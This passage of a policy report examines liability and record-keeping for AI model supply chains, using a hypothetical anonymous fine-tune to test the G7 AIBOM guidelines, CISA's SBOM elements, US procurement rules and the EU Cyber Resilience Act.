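The argument is much weaker when applied to the hub. Running the same $20,000 tests on 3 million models would cost $60 billion, more than four times what NVIDIA agreed to pay for Hugging Face. A hub with full liability would probably remove most models from small publishers, including honest publishers. It would be more reasonable to hold the hub responsible for things it can do at that scale, such as keeping upload records, checking signatures and acting on complaints.

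The rule can be unfair even to the company. The tests in the example miss half of all faults, so a careful company could still have to pay for a fault it had no realistic way of finding. Under Bovens's definition, an actor also has to explain its own conduct. The company can explain why it chose the model and how it tested it, but not why anon-tuner used those conversations. Compensation from the company would help the injured users, but the person who caused the fault would still not have to answer to anyone.

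The rule could also discourage people from identifying themselves. If the company goes bankrupt and the hub isn't liable, the search for an identified party moves back past the two anonymous accounts to the laboratory, even if lab-7b never had the fault. The laboratory would face this because it had published under its own name, so another developer might release its next model anonymously. A volunteer who quantized models under a real name would run the same risk.

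Making each party responsible only for its own part of the chain would remove most of this unfairness. The laboratory would answer for lab-7b, the hub for how it handled the upload and any complaints, and the company for choosing, testing and repairing the model in its app. Each party could then use its records to defend itself. For example, the laboratory wouldn't have to pay for harm caused by the fine-tune if it could prove which weights it had released and tests found no fault in them. But some injured users would get no compensation, because no identified party would be responsible for what anon-tuner did.

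## What governments recommend and require

If the company in the running example has to pay for the damage that helper-7b caused, it will probably ask for better records next time. Governments can ask for records before anything goes wrong. They can recommend a file format, set the minimum content of a record, refuse to buy products without a record, or require records by law. A developer can ignore the first two without penalty, but a supplier that doesn't meet a buying rule loses the sale, and a manufacturer that breaks a law may be fined.

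As of December 2026, most measures that deal specifically with AIBOMs are recommendations or proposals. Binding measures mainly cover ordinary software or the sale of AI to a government.

### Formats and technical guidelines

Governments largely leave the choice of format to industry. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies published on July 29, names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two formats in wide use. It advises buyers to accept any format that is widely used, machine-readable and compatible with other tools. It drops SWID tags, a third format included in NTIA's 2021 version, because they never became widely used.

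Two of the partners have written their own detailed guidelines. Germany's BSI describes technical requirements for SBOMs in TR-03183-2, part of a series for manufacturers on cyber resilience. Version 2.0 of the *Technical Guidelines on Bill of Materials* from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, covers several kinds of bill of materials, including AIBOMs. Neither document is a law, but a buyer can require compliance with either one in a contract.

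### The G7's minimum elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, its first guidance on the content of AIBOMs. The group had outlined the idea in June 2025, with an illustrative list of subjects to cover. Experts led by BSI and Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement from the French agency ANSSI, describes the result as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect from an AIBOM.

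The guidelines are voluntary and create no requirement, standard or law. They add 50 elements, grouped in seven clusters, to the minimum elements for an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and format |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its producer, components, data flows and intended use |
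| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, description, hash, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

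The author signature protects the AIBOM itself, and the model hash links it to a specific model. SPDX makes the hash optional, so an AIBOM that follows the G7 list would identify its model more reliably than one that only meets SPDX's requirements.

However, the hash is loosely defined. The definition comes from ordinary software and refers to an "executable component artifact", although weights can't run on their own. The example is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so one author could hash the weights and another the configuration file, and both would have followed the guidelines. The group also doesn't explain how to combine the hashes of Lab-7b's four weight files into one value.

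Lineage is part of the model description, along with the model's capabilities, limitations and software dependencies, and has no element of its own. The group wants authors to name the parent of a fine-tune and any model used for distillation, which the CycloneDX guide leaves out of its list of changes to record. But a program can't search descriptions reliably. A company searching for derivatives of lab-7b would find "fine-tuned from lab-7b" but miss "built on the laboratory's small chat model".

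An author could also record lineage in the metadata cluster, which has an element for stating that one component includes another or is "largely derived" from it. The group intended the second option for modified copies of software, but a fine-tune would fit the definition. If some authors use this element and others use the description, a search for lineage has to cover both.

The group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide and do by itself. This would help users judge how much damage a compromised system could cause. The group recognized the importance of autonomy but did not give it a separate element because countries may handle it differently, for example through safety requirements. An AIBOM may still give some indication of autonomy, since its description of data flows can include the protocols AI agents use to communicate with each other.

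The guidelines also warn that an AIBOM "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. Users have to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A scanner can look up a software library in a database of known flaws, but it would find nothing about the helper-chats dataset, because only anon-tuner knows what is in it.

### The G7 elements for helper-7b

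Suppose anon-tuner decided to follow the guidelines when it published helper-7b. It wants to hide that the conversations in helper-chats are stolen, but has no reason to hide the parent model.

| Element | Likely entry | Would anon-tuner give a full and true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM author | anon-tuner | Only the account name |
| Author signature | A valid signature from a new account | Yes, but it identifies only the account |
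| Model hash | The hash of helper-7b's weights | Yes, and anyone can check it |
| Model description | "Chat model fine-tuned from lab-7b" | Yes, though nobody can confirm it from the AIBOM |
| Training properties | "Fine-tune of all weights" | Yes |
| Dataset hash | Blank | It could, but the forum's owner might recognize the file |
| Dataset provenance | "Written by volunteers" | It could, but it would lie |
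| Dataset sensitivity | "No personal data" | It could, but it would lie |
| Data used to train lab-7b | Unknown | It couldn't, because the laboratory keeps the data private |
| Cybersecurity policy | Blank | It has none, and no website with a contact for reporting flaws |
| System uptime | Blank | It couldn't, because this depends on the company's app |

Anon-tuner would answer truthfully mostly where the answer is harmless or where anyone with the weights could catch a lie. Anon-tuner has a reason to falsify the dataset entries, which the company needs most.

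Twelve of the 50 elements describe the app or its operation, and the company would have to supply them in its own AIBOM. It could also hash the quantized file and copy the second account's name from the hub. For the fine-tune, it would have to rely on anon-tuner's AIBOM, and might repeat in good faith that volunteers wrote the conversations. The company's signature would show only that the company had made the statement. The guidelines list the AIBOM's author and the model's producer separately, so a reader could at least see that the company was describing someone else's model.

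### The general SBOM elements of July 2026

The list of SBOM elements that CISA and its partners published in July replaces NTIA's from 2021. It applies to all software, including AI, but adds no elements for models or datasets and refers readers to the G7 guidelines for those. The list creates no new requirements, but CISA and its partners want organizations to use it when they produce SBOMs or request them from suppliers.

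The number of data fields has grown from seven to 17. The new ones include the hash of each component, its licence and the author's signature. NTIA's version required only the top level of a program's components, while the new one covers all of them, however deeply nested. CISA and its partners consider this feasible because the software for making SBOMs is much better than it was in 2021.

An SBOM's author should now state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, which would remove the ambiguity of SPDX's "NoAssertion". Buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. Under this rule, the laboratory would mark lab-7b's training data as withheld, while the company would mark it as unknown, showing buyers how little it knows about its own model. If nobody can tell who produced an open-source component, the author should also record its provenance as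 unknown.

The July list fits derivative models less well than the G7 guidelines do. It defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component needs the other to operate. An adapter needs its parent model, but helper-7b runs without lab-7b, so an author who applied the definition literally would leave lab-7b out. The July list also allows only one producer per component, whereas the G7 guidelines let an author name both the company that trained a model and the one that fine-tuned it.

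CISA and its partners expect a complete SBOM to let recipients conclude that a product is unaffected by a flaw in any component the SBOM doesn't list. This works for a library such as log4j, since somebody can also scan the program for it. For training data, the conclusion would be safe only if the developer had listed every dataset used to train the model and its parent models, which few developers do.

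The document treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as separate from its signature and leaves both outside the scope of the list. It suggests using tools that analyse finished programs to look for unlisted components. The nearest equivalent for AI is comparing a model's weights with those of possible parent models, but this can't reveal an unlisted dataset.

### US defence purchases

A government can require a record from its own suppliers without regulating anyone else. The United States relied heavily on this approach after Executive Order 14028, then partly withdrew from it. A 2022 memorandum told agencies to collect self-attestations from software producers that they followed secure development practices. The White House rescinded the memorandum in January 2026, and each agency now decides whether to ask for these attestations.

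Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Suppliers have nothing to comply with under the section until the department writes those requirements into its contracts. The Research Service's summary doesn't mention AIBOMs.

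Section 1532 of the same act gives the department a practical reason to want them. It bans the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, including China, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver. The Congressional Research Service doesn't discuss whether the ban extends to derivatives that other companies publish. Rakuten's model, for example, is built on DeepSeek V3, but a buyer couldn't tell that from the publisher's nationality.

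*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), proposed in the House by an Oregon representative, would go much further. Under its text of June 25, 2026, the Defense Department could not sign, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor had first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. It isn't clear whether the House ever voted on the amendment.

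Bynum would have required several things that the G7 guidelines recommend loosely or omit:

| Subject | G7 guidelines | House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Part of the model description | A separate entry for every model and dataset |
| Autonomy | No separate element | Each agent's ability to read, write and execute |
| Changes | Date and version | A log of who changed each component, when and why |
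| Data used while running | A description of data flows | Every source the model accessed in production |
| Status | Voluntary | A condition of the contract |

The amendment doesn't define "lineage", so a contractor couldn't tell whether to name only the model's parent or every model it descends from. It also has no provision for marking an entry as unknown. A contractor would have to list the datasets used to train each model, with their origin and licensing, but most developers of released models don't disclose all of this. Read strictly, the amendment would have kept most open-weight models out of the department's purchases.

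It would certainly have excluded the company's app, because the company couldn't list the data behind lab-7b or give a reliable origin for helper-chats. The app could qualify only if the company switched to a fully documented model such as Open-1B or persuaded the laboratory to disclose its data to the department in confidence.

### The GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has adopted a contract clause on large language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation from its regulations. It applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, which will require another round of public comment.

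An early draft from the spring came closer to an inventory. It would have given contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose all the AI systems they used, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). GSA published a narrower draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3, according to its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The final clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

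Will's account of the final terms mentions no AIBOM, model signature or list of components. The clause focuses on what happens to government data. The nearest thing to such a record is evidence of compliance. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, contractors have to show that they passed the terms on to subcontractors, collected attestations from them and documented their checks. They must also report a material violation within 72 hours and tell the government within seven days if a change to the model materially weakens its safeguards or performance.

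The clause treats models differently according to how much their developers publish. An open-weight model has public weights but not public training code or data, while a fully open model has all three. Contractors must pass the requirements on foreign control down the supply chain for open-weight models, but not for fully open ones. This gives developers a small incentive to publish their data. Lab-7b and helper-7b would both count as open-weight.

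Much of the dispute over the drafts concerned developers who publish weights and have no further part in the contract. PSC (2026), a group of government contractors, called the obligations that the June draft would have passed on to these developers "unworkable". ACT, a trade association, wanted an exemption for developers who don't host a service (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). Will reports that an NVIDIA executive wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

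GSA largely accepted this argument. The final clause counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it supplies something for the contract and handles government data. If the company sold its app to an agency and ran helper-7b on its own servers, anon-tuner would never see that data and so would have no duties. The company would have to use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, but anon-tuner would probably not be one of them.

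### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest example of a law that requires an SBOM. It covers products with digital elements, including apps and connected devices. The Act has been in force since December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. The SBOM requirement does not apply until December 11, 2027.

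Manufacturers will have to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. It must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers have to show it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Those that break the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

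If the company sells its app in the EU, it is a manufacturer and needs an SBOM. The SBOM may not have to include the model, because the Act defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. Even if the company listed the quantized file, it could leave out helper-7b and lab-7b. The file was derived from those models, but they aren't parts of the app, so a list of top-level dependencies wouldn't include them. The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and elements, and could use that power to settle such questions.

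Open-source developers get lighter treatment. Someone who publishes free software outside any commercial activity is not a manufacturer under the Act. An open-source steward is an organization, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they have no SBOM duty and don't face fines.

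Anon-tuner is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, since it sells nothing and isn't an organization. It counts as a "producer" in the July list, where CISA and its partners use the term for anyone who creates a component and note that not all producers are manufacturers in the EU's sense.

The Act also requires manufacturers to check that the third-party components they use, including free ones, don't compromise the product's security. This duty falls on the company because it chose the quantized copy of helper-7b. The EU AI Act separately requires technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, but exempts many open-source ones.

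### The argument over mandates

Allan Friedman, who ran NTIA's project on software bills of materials (SBOMs), is their best-known advocate. The case for them is that an organization can't respond to a flaw in a component, such as log4j, if it doesn't know it uses that component. CISA and its partners say SBOMs won't solve every problem but are a necessary step.

Critics expect suppliers to produce files that nobody reads. In its January 2026 memorandum, the White House complained that the earlier rules had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The GSA clause is a small example of the problem. GSA deleted its list of "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The principles remain in an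 executive order, so the request still has meaning, but a supplier could easily answer it with boilerplate.

Few developers or companies check the signatures and attestations they receive with ordinary software, which supports part of the criticism. Advocates can reply that an SBOM is useful even if nobody reads it for years, as long as a program can search it when a flaw appears.

Whether AIBOMs save an agency money depends partly on how often it needs them. In an invented example, an agency uses 500 AI products, and keeping an accurate AIBOM for each costs $10,000 a year, or $5 million in total. When someone discovers planted text in a popular dataset, the agency needs to know which products are affected. Without AIBOMs, its staff spend two days on each product at $1,000 a day, so each discovery costs $1 million. The AIBOMs would pay for themselves if there were five such discoveries a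 year.

But if only 39% of the AIBOMs listed any datasets, the share that Erfan and colleagues found on Hugging Face, the staff would still have to investigate the other 305 products. Each search would save $390,000, and the agency would need about 13 discoveries a year to break even. These figures leave out the value of a faster response, which could matter far more than staff time if the planted text was dangerous. They also assume that the agency has a system for searching the files, since it saves nothing if it never opens them.

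It is therefore easier to justify requiring complete records that a buyer's software can use than requiring records in general. The US government could test whether AIBOMs are complete before requiring them widely. A department could choose a dataset, ask its contractors which products depend on it, and compare their answers with their AIBOMs. If the AIBOMs didn't list the dataset for most of those products, a stricter format wouldn't help until developers disclosed more about their data.

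### Whom the duties reach

Most of these measures apply to people who sell something. The table gives their status in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI | Voluntary guidelines since May 2026 | Nobody |
| SBOM minimum elements | Guidance since July 29, 2026 | Nobody, unless a buyer puts them in a contract |
| BSI and CERT-In guidelines | Published technical guidelines | Suppliers whose customers require them |
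| US software attestations | Each agency has decided for itself since January 2026 | Suppliers to agencies that ask |
| Section 1513 | Law | The Defense Department, and contractors once it sets requirements |
| House amendment | Proposal from June 25, 2026, with no known vote | Nobody |
| GSA clause | Policy since October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow | Contractors that sell language models, and subcontractors that handle government data |
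| Cyber Resilience Act | In force, with the SBOM duty from December 11, 2027 | Manufacturers that sell in the EU |

None of these measures requires anon-tuner or the second account to keep a record. Both accounts give their models away, have no contracts and could be run from any country. Extending the duties to everyone who publishes a model would mostly burden hobbyists and researchers who use their own names, because a regulator can't fine an account whose owner it can't find.

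The measures could still affect anonymous publishers through their users. If the Defense Department refused to buy undocumented models, its contractors would stop choosing them. Publishers who wanted those contractors as users would have to document their models or have a service like TrainCo attest the fine-tune. Anon-tuner might not care, since it earns nothing from helper-7b. The second account might care if it hoped to build a reputation for its quantized copies. It could fully document its own conversion without knowing anything about helper-chats.

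Buying rules have less effect on products that no government buys. If the company's app were a popular consumer product with no public contracts, only a law like the Cyber Resilience Act would apply to it. Under that law, the company gives the SBOM to the authorities on request, so the app's users may never see it. Somebody harmed by the app's answers would have to persuade a regulator to request the SBOM, which might list only the four-bit copy of the model.
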